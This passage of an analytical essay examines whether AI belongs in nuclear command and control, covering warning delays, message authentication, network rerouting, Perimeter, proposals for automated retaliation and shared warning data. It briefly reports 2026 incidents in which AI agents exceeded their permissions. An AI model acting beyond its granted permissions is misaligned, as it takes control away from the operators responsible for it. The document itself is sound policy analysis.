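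A written rule could protect the time that new software saves. It might forbid anyone to ask the president for a launch decision before the radars have had time to report, and require the commander of STRATCOM to justify any change in the deadline separately from any change in software. To check whether people follow the rule, evaluators could record during exercises when each piece of evidence reaches the person playing the president and when someone first presses for a decision, then compare those times before and after the new software arrives.

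### Waiting for proof

Changing the procedure could also remove most of the time pressure. Falcone and colleagues argue for "decide under attack", an idea they credit to Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD. After a warning, the president could order delayed retaliation. If the warning proved false, he would cancel the order. If an attack killed him or cut his communications, the forces would carry out the order. To avoid alarming the other side, he could also hold back part of the response, for instance by readying submarines and land-based missiles but keeping the bombers on the ground.

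The article opens with an imaginary sergeant who has less than two minutes to judge a warning from a machine-learning system that no longer lets him see the raw data. The new posture would help him more than better software could, because he would report the warning at once and keep checking it, and a later correction would still count.

The strongest possible check on a warning is whether anything explodes. If the predicted time of impact passes without an explosion, the warning was wrong. American satellites also carry sensors that detect the flash of a nuclear explosion. A president who waited past the time of impact could learn whether there had been an attack, while a program that disagreed with the warning could only change how likely an attack seemed.

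The usual case against waiting is that the silo missiles would be lost. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of them survive a first strike. That depends heavily on how well the attack works. The United States has 400 of these missiles. If an enemy aimed two warheads at each silo and each warhead had an 80% chance of destroying it, only

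400 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 16

would survive. With a 30% chance, 196 would. The argument for waiting is safer if it relies on submarines, whose survival does not depend on those percentages.

A delayed order has a danger of its own, because it goes ahead unless someone stops it. Suppose that 100 false alarms were serious enough to reach a president, and that under the present posture he would launch in 10 of them. A delayed order is easier to give, so he might issue one in 50. If cancellation failed once in 100 attempts, there would be

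50 × 0.01 = 0.5

mistaken launches instead of 10. If it failed once in five, there would again be 10, and the reform would have gained nothing. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might fake a warning across several systems and then disrupt communications. They reply that in a false alarm the alternative links would still be working, which is reasonable for an accident and less so for a deliberate deception.

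The president could instead issue no order until sensors confirmed an explosion. A failed link would then lead to no launch. This approach requires someone with authority to survive the first explosions and be able to reach the forces.

| Procedure | If the warning is false | If the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Launch under attack | Missiles cannot be recalled | Most silo missiles can escape |
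| Delayed order, cancelled if false | Safe if the cancellation arrives | Surviving forces retaliate even without the president |
| No order until an explosion | No launch unless detonation reports are also false | Retaliation depends on a surviving leader and working links |

The last procedure is clearly the safest if the alarm is false, and it needs no AI. It suits the United States better than a country with few submarines at sea or a capital minutes from enemy missiles. An explosion shows that an attack is real but doesn't prove who launched it. Software that matched the missile tracks, the bomb's characteristics and earlier intelligence could help identify the attacker, and analysts would have hours to check its answer.

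Both kinds of delay make communications more important. A president who waits needs links that still work after nuclear explosions, and one who issues a delayed order needs any cancellation to reach every crew that received the order.

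## Getting orders through, after the 2010 loss of contact with 50 missiles

Shortly before two in the morning on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. The missiles made up a ninth of the American land-based missile force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). The crews had no launch order to pass on that night, but the same fault could have delayed an order or a cancellation if one had been sent.

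### One centre out of turn

The missiles belonged to a squadron with five underground launch control centres, connected to the silos by buried cables. Each centre normally controls ten missiles. The centres regularly check the missiles' condition by sending them electronic queries, and they have to take turns because they share one network.

That night one centre transmitted in the wrong time slot. An Air Force spokesman said it "didn't wait to take its turn" (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). The signals collided, and the crews received information they could not verify. Air & Space Forces Magazine compares the effect to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

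The crews did not understand this at first. VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong* draws on transcripts of the base's telephone calls, in which a lieutenant tells support staff he has no idea what is happening. The crews isolated the problem by giving one centre control of all 50 missiles, and they soon had four of the five centres back on the network. Security teams spent several hours checking every silo.

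Air Force investigators traced the loss of contact to a replacement circuit card that was not fully in its slot. Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* gives the gap as an eighth of an inch, while VICE News gives a sixteenth. A technician had fitted the card about ten hours earlier, and either he had not pushed it in properly or vibration had worked it loose. Early press reports, repeated in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), blamed a power failure, but the Air Force denied that there had been one.

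Similar faults had occurred twice in 1998. One recommendation that year was to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards after replacing any, to check that they were level. The investigators wrote in November 2010 that this "may have prevented the situation completely". According to the Associated Press, the Air Force had never carried out some of the 1998 recommendations.

Officials said the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected", because an airborne launch centre could have taken over. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* adds that the United States keeps bombers and submarines as well as land-based missiles so that a failure in one force leaves the others ready. John Noonan, a former launch officer who was less satisfied, told a panel covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer* that in 300 shifts he had seen contact with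 a single missile fail three or four times. If such failures were independent, 50 at once would be practically impossible, but the missiles shared a network, so one loose card could cause a common-cause failure across all of them.

Bruce Blair, another former launch officer, thought most people should have been worrying about the "never" half of the always/never requirement, which is to prevent unauthorised launches. In TIME's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, he explained that crews normally have about 30 minutes to cancel an unauthorised launch command. During the outage they could neither detect nor cancel one. Blair called this a remote, worst-case danger, and any command would still have needed the right unlock codes. But the official assurance that a backup aircraft could send a launch order addressed only part of the problem, because the aircraft did not restore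 the crews' ability to stop an unauthorised one.

### What delivery must guarantee

Once the command centre has written an emergency action message, every crew it is meant for must receive it unchanged, with proof that it comes from an authorised sender. The crews must not obey any other message, even a genuine old order that reaches them again.

Engineers have exact methods for this. With a message authentication code, the sender and the crew hold the same secret key. The sender's equipment combines the key with the whole message to calculate a short code, which it attaches to the message. The crew's equipment repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the codes match. A change to any character gives a completely different code. A cyclic redundancy check, like the one NORAD added in 1980, catches accidental errors too, but anyone can calculate it, so it does not prove who sent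 the message. If the authentication code has 128 bits, a random guess would match it once in

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

attempts. A serial number or time inside the message lets the equipment reject an old order. The United States does not publish the details of its own method.

A strict check will sometimes reject a genuine order that arrives damaged, but repetition can make up for this. Suppose that each copy has a 20% chance of arriving too garbled to pass. If five copies travel by independent routes, the chance that none passes is

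0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,000, and the chance of accepting a false order remains negligible. A warning system has no such easy remedy, because nobody can define exactly what an attack will look like. Designers of an order can define a valid one to the last character.

A learned model would give up this advantage. VICE News describes the launch codes as about the length of a tweet, which was then 140 characters. A model that read each character correctly 99.99% of the time would get the whole message right with probability

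0.9999¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.986,

so about one message in 70 would contain an error. Such a model would be excellent at transcribing speech but much worse than ordinary digital equipment at copying an order.

A model that tried to repair a damaged message would be more dangerous still. It would fill a gap with whatever characters seemed most likely, and the result could look perfectly normal. An exact check rejects the damaged copy and the crew waits for the next one. (Error-correcting codes can repair some damage safely, because the sender adds extra digits for that purpose and engineers know how many errors the code can correct.)

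In a debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Paul Scharre said AI was nowhere near reliable enough for uses that "require zero tolerance for failures". He was speaking mainly about warning, where no method meets that standard. His objection is stronger for the content and authentication of an order, because exact methods already handle both far better than AI.

### Land lines, radio, aircraft and satellites

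The forces receive orders by several kinds of link, each with different weaknesses.

| Path | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Land lines and buried cables | Fast, private and able to carry a lot of data | Fixed in place, and dependent on equipment along the route |
| Very-low-frequency radio | Reaches submarines underwater | Slow, with few transmitters |
| High-frequency radio | Crosses oceans without a relay | Quality varies with the state of the upper atmosphere |
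| Aircraft | Can move, and can take over from ground centres | Fuel and crew fatigue limit time in the air |
| Satellites | Cover large areas at once | Few in number, and dependent on ground terminals |

Russia can also broadcast orders from rockets in flight, as part of its Perimeter system.

The US Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which handles launch-order messages, used eight-inch floppy disks until June 2019. An Air Force spokesman, quoted in bdnews24's *Update complete*, said the solid-state storage that replaced them held far more messages and helped operators to respond. The system's 1970s IBM computer stayed in use for the time being, according to PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks*.

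Floppy disks hold digital data too, so the more important change is from isolated machines to networked ones. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi was too confident when he defended the old system in an interview reported by The Washington Times (2019), saying, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." VICE News points out that malicious software damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010 although the plant's computers had no internet connection. Blair adds that a Pentagon-led investigation in the 1990s found an unprotected way into the naval network that carries launch orders to submarines, and that the Navy then overhauled the system.

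Isolating nuclear systems from other networks still removes many opportunities for an intruder. In late 2016 Werner Dahm, who chaired the Air Force's scientific advisory board, said that future nuclear systems would be "network-connected". A Pentagon report a few months later warned against networking new nuclear systems by default. In 2010 the crews could find the faulty centre and take it off the network, but Andrew Futter, a British specialist in nuclear cybersecurity, told VICE News that modern equipment might make simple repairs harder because fewer people would understand how it worked.

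The Air Force has not decided how its next missile, Sentinel, will receive its orders. Defense Daily's *Air Force Explores Digital HF For Sentinel* reported in 2026 that, between 2031 and 2033, digital high-frequency radio might become one of the ways to send them.

### Finding a way around damage

Hruby and Miller propose that AI could monitor the whole network, pick the best path at each moment and set up new ones when links fail. They call this "likely" to be stabilising. Nuclear and conventional forces now share many links, so a conventional war could damage the nuclear network, even by accident. American and Russian doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure. If the network recovered quickly, leaders would have less reason to escalate before they lost the ability to give orders.

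That argument assumes the leaders know the network has recovered. A program might find a new path to a launch centre while the president's screen still showed the old path as down. A clear display of which forces remain in contact would therefore do as much for stability as the rerouting. Submarines are an exception because they avoid transmitting and often cannot confirm that a message arrived.

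A small invented network shows how rerouting works. A headquarters can reach a launch centre through a cable exchange or through a radio station, and another link joins the exchange to the station. Damage cuts the link from the headquarters to the exchange and the one from the radio station to the launch centre. Both normal routes have failed, but the message can still travel

headquarters → radio station → exchange → launch centre.

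To find this path, the software needs a current list of working links and a standard rule for searching them, but not machine learning. In the early 1960s Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed a network that would route messages around nuclear damage in much this way, with each relay following simple rules.

The table compares four ways to send an order, assuming that each link in the example has a 70% chance of surviving, independently of the others.

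| Method | Chance that the order arrives |
|---|---|
| Copies on both normal routes, with no link between them | 74% |
| Copies on every surviving path, with the extra link | 80% |
| One path chosen by a program that picks a working path 95% of the time when one exists | 76% |
| Copies on three separate normal routes, with no links between them | 87% |

An order is short enough for every relay to forward every copy. If they all do, the order arrives whenever any working path exists, and no program can do better by choosing a path. The third separate route also helps more than the extra link, although it would cost more to build.

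AI could help more with traffic that is too large to send by every route, such as video conferences, sensor data or reports on the state of the forces. A learned program might predict that a radio link is about to fade, or detect a relay that is losing messages even though its status reads as normal. War damage would look very different from the peacetime records the program had learned from, so its predictions could be wrong when they mattered. For launch orders, it could choose which route to try first, but a fixed rule should still send copies by all the others.

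This also weakens Major General Neuman's argument in the TWZ report that AI must choose the route because a human operator cannot tell which routes an enemy has compromised. With sound encryption and authentication, a compromised relay can delay or block a copy of the order, but it cannot read it, or alter it without the crew's equipment detecting the change. A correct copy sent by another route would still get through.

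### Repairing equipment before it fails

At the same 2025 panel, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to find trends in past data, so staff could plan maintenance and upgrades and avoid unexpected interruptions. Machine learning is better suited to studying equipment failures than nuclear attacks, because equipment wears out regularly and each failure leaves a record.

The records are hard to use, however. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported in August 2026 that maintenance data for the Minuteman III sits in some 60 disconnected systems, and that the Air Force wants one AI interface to them. The missiles might have to stay in service until they are 66 or 80 years old. A technician who could search all earlier cases of centres transmitting out of turn might have found the 1998 reports within minutes. But faster searches would not fix the Air Force's failure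 to act on all of the reports it already had.

Predicting failures can also lead to new ones, because technicians may replace too many parts. Suppose that 10 of a system's 10,000 cards will fail in the coming year, and that one replacement in 200 leaves a card badly fitted. If a program flags 100 cards, including eight of the ten, replacing them prevents eight failures and causes an average of 0.5 new ones. If it flags 2,000 cards to catch all ten, the replacements cause an average of ten new faults, and the Air Force gains nothing. The 2010 outage began with a replacement card, so checking the technician's work would be worthwhile even if the predictions became very good.

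### Detecting intruders

Hruby and Miller are more cautious about using AI to detect network intruders, which they call "potentially" stabilising. A state that trusted its network would be less afraid of losing control of its weapons, and an enemy who expected an intrusion to fail would have less reason to attempt one. But if only one side had good defences, or could defeat the other's, the imbalance might make a crisis worse. They note that civilian defences such as spam filters and antivirus programs have used AI since at least 2005, and advise learning from AI's use in less dangerous military systems before bringing it into NC3.

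A launch network carries far less varied traffic than an office network, so designers can list every permitted type of message and time slot, and a simple program can report anything else. In 2010 such a program could have identified the centre that was transmitting out of turn. It is unclear from public accounts whether the crews had one. A machine-learning detector would be more useful on the surrounding maintenance, supply and office networks, where no one could write a complete list of permitted traffic.

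A learned detector should be able to warn operators about unusual traffic, but not to block a message that has passed authentication. A genuine launch order would be about the most unusual message the network ever carried, so the detector might flag it. Exercises with test messages would help, but the rest of the traffic during a war would also be unfamiliar. If the detector could block messages by itself, a false positive might stop a real order or its cancellation.

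Outsiders have little basis for judging how well today's networks would resist an intruder. After the Wyoming outage, President Obama ordered an inquiry into whether someone could hack into the arsenal and launch a missile. The resulting report, "Red Domino", was still secret when VICE News wrote about it. Blair said the report had found the missiles vulnerable to a cyberattack that could disable them, but Robert Morris, one of its co-authors, said that "everything came back clean". Borja, then a researcher at Stanford University, notes that the Defense Science Board later found that nobody had carried out a full cyber inspection of the arsenal beyond the land-based missiles. In 2017 the board called for a programme to certify the cybersecurity of all nuclear forces and NC3.

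### Should learned software be in the network at all?

Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, argue that states should keep machine learning out of NC3 altogether. Engineers secure a computer by restricting what it does, what data it receives and which networks it joins, so that an intruder has as few ways in as possible. Software that handles complicated tasks by itself needs more functions and more inputs, so it works against all these restrictions.

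Machine learning adds problems because its decisions are hard to explain and deceptive inputs can fool it. Avin and Amadae wrote in 2019 that years of research had produced no robust defence against such inputs.

For NC3, they recommend isolation, backup systems, trusted suppliers, cryptographic guarantees and formal verification. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. It is practical for a small program that checks an authentication code, but not for a large trained model, which has no complete specification to check against. Verifying the software would also not have detected the loose card in Wyoming in 2010.

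Avin and Amadae also worry about how doubts over security would affect leaders. A government that didn't know its network was damaged might make reckless threats, while one that overestimated its weakness might strike early. They concede that it is hard to describe a complete chain of events from a fault in an outlying system to an unauthorised launch. They base their case on how much could be lost and how many places a patient enemy could search for a weakness.

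Hruby and Miller accept much of this, including the danger that an enemy could subvert the defensive AI, but they argue that a modern digital network will face automated attacks and that AI may become "necessary" to detect them. Avin and Amadae partly agree. They allow machine learning to monitor supply chains, infrastructure and conventional intelligence systems, but would exclude it from NC3 and from the sensors that support nuclear decisions.

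Developments in 2026 strengthen both arguments. OpenAI has rated models "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical" in its risk framework. These are the company's own ratings, and they do not show that a model could enter an isolated military network. But they make it unwise to plan a network that will last for decades around what attackers could do in 2019. AI companies also disclosed several incidents that year in which their agents exceeded their permissions, which is a good reason not to give a defensive agent broad control of a live nuclear network.

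STRATCOM's plans may also make NC3 harder to isolate. Avin and Amadae advise against external contracts for NC3, but Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* reported in 2026 that the command was inviting companies and universities to work with it on the network. Outside expertise could improve the equipment, but STRATCOM must check the software and staff of each new supplier.

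AI can provide much of its benefit for defence without being connected to the live network. Engineers could use it to search a separate copy of the software for flaws, then repair and retest the code before installing it. AI could also draft proofs for formal verification. A small conventional program would check every step and reject any mistake, so engineers would not have to trust the AI, but they would still have to make sure that the specification described the behaviour they wanted. Staff would need to repeat the search for flaws as attackers' tools improved, and repairs could be slow because any change to launch software needs careful testing. In the meantime, operators would have to rely on isolation, fixed rules and the other routes.

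## Perimeter and shared warning as ways to remove the pressure to launch early

A leader who expects incoming missiles to destroy his forces, or his means of commanding them, has a reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Soviet engineers tried to weaken that reason with Perimeter, a backup system that could send out a launch order even if the leaders were dead. Perimeter entered service and apparently still exists. Around 2000, American and Russian officials tried to make doubtful warnings rarer by agreeing to share data on missile launches through a joint centre, but the centre never opened.

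### What outsiders know about Perimeter

Much of the public account comes from Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist whose superiors told him in 1984 to get the troubled system working. He described it in the early 1990s to Blair, the former American launch officer, and later published a book on nuclear command, according to a column by the journalist David Hoffman in West Hawaii Today (2012). There is little official confirmation, but *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty.

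The most careful account of the procedure is *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), by Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces. He explains that in peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. After a warning, the leaders can send a preliminary command, which opens the communication links but does not order a launch. The General Staff then waits for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Russian territory.

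The preliminary command also allows a reserve command post to give the launch order itself, but only if the post confirms that nuclear weapons have exploded and has lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the system uses radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect explosions.

The reserve post can then launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters. In flight, the rockets broadcast the order directly to the missile silos, so it can get through even if every cable and command post in between has been destroyed.

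| Part of the system | What the sources report | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | On duty in 2011 | Official statement |
| Start of service | 1985 or 1986 | Sources differ by a year |
| Conditions for a launch order | Preliminary command, nuclear explosions, lost contact with the leaders | Yarynich's book, which Podvig accepts |
| Crew | A few duty officers in a deep bunker, or a single man | Former insiders, with differing details |
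| Crew's freedom to refuse | Nothing definite | Unknown |
| Command rockets | Broadcast to silos, and to submarines according to Ryabikhin | Firm for silos |
| AI software at its core | A claim that Ryabikhin marks as unconfirmed | Very weak |

The main dispute about Perimeter is whether it needs people at all. Blair (2014) wrote that the Soviets built an apparatus that "automated retaliation". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 Wired article by Nicholas Thompson, instead describes launch authority passing to one man in a bunker.

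A Soviet document from 1985, quoted in Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), supports the second version. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw military industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee, complained that too little attention had gone to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would switch on in a crisis after notifying the enemy. He is unlikely to have complained if Perimeter already worked that way. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union never built the automatic version. The document cannot show what Russia has done since, and an Interfax headline in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* says only that Perimeter "has been modernized".

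RAND lists a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three paths to an accidental nuclear war. The conditions are much stricter than those for an ordinary warning, because the reserve post must both detect explosions and lose contact with Moscow. But a war could appear to meet both conditions without a nuclear attack. Conventional missiles might cut the links to Moscow, and a damaged Russian warhead or power station might then set off the radiation sensors. The other sensors should show no nuclear blast, and officers in the bunker might question the mismatch, but only if they had the data and the freedom to do so.

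An earlier false alert suggests that such crews do use their judgement. In the mid-1970s a fault sent an automatic alert order to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. According to Podvig, the crew of only one centre obeyed it, and the others recognised the mistake. This is reassuring about false orders, but it also suggests that some crews might hesitate over a real one.

### Yarynich's case for waiting

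One purpose of Perimeter, according to Yarynich, was to restrain Soviet leaders. If they knew retaliation was certain, they could wait to see whether a warning was true. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes another of Thompson's sources, Zheleznyakov, who said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". Thompson says in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) that the Soviets built Perimeter partly "to deter themselves".

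The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose that a leader counts the harm of launching on a false alarm as 100, and the harm of failing to retaliate against a real attack as 60. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is real and *q* the chance that waiting will cost him his ability to retaliate. Launching at once looks better to him only if

*p* × *q* × 60 > (1 − *p*) × 100, or *p* > 100 / (100 + 60*q*).

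If *q*, the probability that waiting would disarm him, is 0.9, a leader launches when he is more than 65% sure of the attack. If Perimeter cuts *q* to 0.1, he launches only when he is more than 94% sure. A leader who is 80% sure would launch in the first case and wait in the second, on the same evidence.

This works only if the leader trusts Perimeter and cares more about being able to retaliate at all than about saving particular missiles. The Soviet military seems to have had this priority. The assumption in one document that Podvig cites was that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

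The testimony about Perimeter's purpose came long afterward, from people with a reason to present their work as a safeguard. Still, it fits Soviet procedure, in which the General Staff normally waited for explosions before anyone could order a launch. Blair disagreed in part, writing that the Soviets also copied the American policy of launching on warning. Podvig accepts that they could have launched on warning but thinks it would have been extremely risky, because their radars stood on their own territory and gave them little time.

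A system like Perimeter can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, though it can restrain a country's own leaders even if it is kept secret. Yarynich told Hoffman that it was "utter stupidity" to keep Perimeter secret. He hoped the two countries would one day explain their command systems to each other, and he wanted them to take missiles off immediate alert.

Russia has not promised to wait for an attack to land before it retaliates. Its 2020 doctrine allows a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 version extends this to a mass launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that these statements are partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the basic procedure is unchanged. But Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, evidently did not think a guaranteed backup was enough to rule out striking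 first. The Interfax report also quotes him as saying that Russia would have to drop its retaliatory doctrine for a pre-emptive one if American missiles returned to Europe.

### A proposal for an American version

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the case, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave ever less time to respond. An enemy might hope to destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation, and a machine that was sure to retaliate would remove that hope.

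The press called Lowther and McGiffin's proposal an American dead hand, but it differs importantly from Perimeter. Perimeter's reserve post acts after nuclear explosions, when a few more minutes make little difference. Lowther and McGiffin were worried about having too little time before the explosions, so their machine would presumably have to judge whether a warning was real. Engineers have the least data for that task and no way to test it realistically.

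Most of the replies were hostile. Luke O'Brien answered in the same magazine that the idea should remain a dead issue. That autumn, Shanahan, who still ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. Schwartz and Horowitz quote Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who are relatively optimistic about nuclear AI but still want a human in the loop for any use of the weapons.

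The United States also has simpler ways to make retaliation certain. Its submarines would survive the attack that Lowther and McGiffin feared, though someone would still have to send them an order. Blair describes declassified papers in which successive presidents gave generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. This solves the problem without software, but it also increases the number of people who could start a war. From the 1960s until 1991, the Air Force also kept a few Minuteman command rockets, which carried radio transmitters in place of warheads and would have broadcast a message recorded by an officer.

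An automatic system would also be a very attractive target for hackers. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which some teams of officers, officials and academics had a way to hack the other side's nuclear command. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those teams launched a nuclear attack. A known weakness in an automatic system might therefore invite the first strike the system was meant to deter.

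The countries with the most to gain from automation are the least able to do it safely. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that states will accept riskier automation when they fear losing the ability to strike back. A country with a few dozen missiles and no submarines at sea would find such automation far more tempting than the United States should. It would probably have fewer warning sensors and less money for testing.

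### Do automated threats frighten people more?

Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automation might make a nuclear threat more believable. A human leader may back down because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. A computer would not back down unless its programmers had designed it to. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this kind of commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken.

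The researchers surveyed about 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. All the respondents read about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, but he does not mention nuclear weapons.

Respondents then read another version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, he had switched on an AI system that would launch by itself if Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. The text said British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. Each member of the public saw one form, and the MPs saw both in random sequence.

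| Automated threat compared with a human-controlled one | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

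Both forms of explicit threat worked better than the vague one in all three surveys. In the first survey, support for defying Putin's warning fell from 54% to 45%. Automation's additional effect was less consistent. The first survey's wording stressed that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. When the researchers removed that phrase from the second survey, the public still found the automated threat more credible but was no longer clearly less willing to defy it.

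The MPs' answers are the most relevant and the hardest to interpret. They thought nuclear use about equally likely in both cases, yet fewer of them would refuse to back down when the system was automated. The difference was nine percentage points, or about ten of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for an automated system, or may have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

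The survey told people that the machine was on, but in a real crisis a government would find it much harder to convince the other side of this. It could not easily prove that its software had no hidden off switch, and an enemy would be wise to suspect one. The survey's scenario is also about using a nuclear threat to protect a conquest, so it does not test Lowther and McGiffin's claim that automatic retaliation would deter a surprise attack.

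The automatic launcher could cause an accident whether or not anyone believed the threat. If the warning system produced one serious false alarm a year and the launcher stayed on through a month-long crisis, the chance of a mistaken nuclear launch would be about one in twelve. Explicit threats also increased the British public's support for military spending and reduced its support for nuclear disarmament, compared with the vague threat, so the country making the threat might face a stronger opponent later.

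### Norway's rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was much larger than any launched there before. It headed towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, which brought it into view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Podvig writes that, by all indications, the warning system raised an alarm.

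Norway had announced the launch in advance and named the areas of sea where parts of the rocket would fall. Podvig thinks the most likely explanation is that this notice never reached the radar's operators, and it may not have reached their command centre either.

The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to his commanders during the incident. Podvig doubts this, although many later accounts treat it as the closest a Russian president has come to ordering a launch. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and there is some evidence that aides demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. Early news reports were also unreliable. For example, one said that Russia had shot the rocket down, although Russia had no missile defences in the area, and the news agency withdrew the story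 within about an hour.

Even if Yeltsin's account is true, the standard procedure would have let him send only the preliminary command, and there is no account of him sending it. This is a reason to favour any command system that separates preparing to launch from launching.

In 1995, somebody in Russia probably had Norway's notice of its research rocket launch, but the notice did not reach the offices that needed it. A list of offices that must receive and acknowledge each notice would have fixed the problem. Norway changed its procedures afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 to give each other at least a day's notice of long-range missile tests, but that agreement did not cover a Norwegian research rocket.

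### The centre that never opened

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1998 to share data from their countries' warning systems. In June 2000 Clinton and Putin signed an agreement to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers were to work there together around the clock, each with processed data from their own country's satellites and radars. If only one side's data showed a launch, the officers could ask each other about it immediately.

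A temporary version had already worked over the New Year of 2000, when governments feared that the date change would confuse old computers. Russian officers joined Americans at a base in Colorado to watch American warning data. The permanent centre stalled, reportedly over taxes on the American equipment and who would pay for accidents. Hoffman wrote in 2012 that the two governments had bickered about it for a decade. In 2009, Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to revive the plan, but relations have since become far worse.

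The centre would have been most useful for checking reports of launches by other countries. In January 1978 a Soviet commander showed a visiting party official round a radar site and ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The General Staff received the training data as a warning of a missile attack from China. According to Podvig, an army command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. American satellites could have shown that no missiles had left China, and the United States would have had no obvious reason to lie about it.

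Data that a country shares about its own launches are much harder for its adversary to believe. Suppose a Russian officer thinks there is a 50% chance of an American attack, and the shared American feed then shows no launch. The feed would always show no launch in a false alarm, but in a real attack it would do so only if the United States had managed to falsify the data.

| Chance that an attacker could falsify the feed | Chance that the attack is real, after the feed shows no launch |
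|---|---|
| Certain | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |

If the officer assumes that an attacker would certainly falsify the feed, he can learn nothing from it. A digital signature would not help much, because the suspected attacker owns both the satellite and the signing key.

The data are more convincing if the other side has some control over the sensor. In 2003, researchers at RAND suggested placing warning sensors outside American missile silos so that Russia could see for itself that the missiles were still there. A jointly owned satellite would serve a similar purpose. Both ideas could be carried out without AI, but they would require inspectors, seals and years of negotiation.

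Data shared honestly can also be wrong. Ryabikhin writes that designers eventually removed the visual channel from Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, because they trusted their algorithm more than an operator's training and emotions. Petrov's crew had used that channel in 1983 to check the computer's warning. If Russia's current satellites also lack such a check, American officers receiving their data would need to know.

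### What AI could add to shared warning

The most promising job for software is matching launches to advance notices, which could also help a president's advisers. If every country filled in the same fixed form, an ordinary database would be enough. Until then, a language model could turn each notice into the same set of fields, and an officer could check the result days before the launch.

A simple matching program should keep checking after it finds a notice that fits. Once the rocket's engines stop, the radar can calculate where it will fall. If that point is within the announced area, the notice is probably true. If it is near Moscow, the program should raise the alarm again, regardless of the notice. This check uses the radar's own measurements, so it works even if the other government is lying. It does not protect against an attack that begins with a different missile while everyone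 is watching the announced one.

AI could also continuously compare the two sides' data and find small, persistent differences, such as a clock that runs two seconds late or a radar that measures height incorrectly. Officers could then resolve these in peacetime and would be less likely to mistake one for deception in a crisis. Each side would need to carefully isolate the shared system from its own warning network, because a cyberattack could cause a false warning (Carnegie Endowment, 2019).

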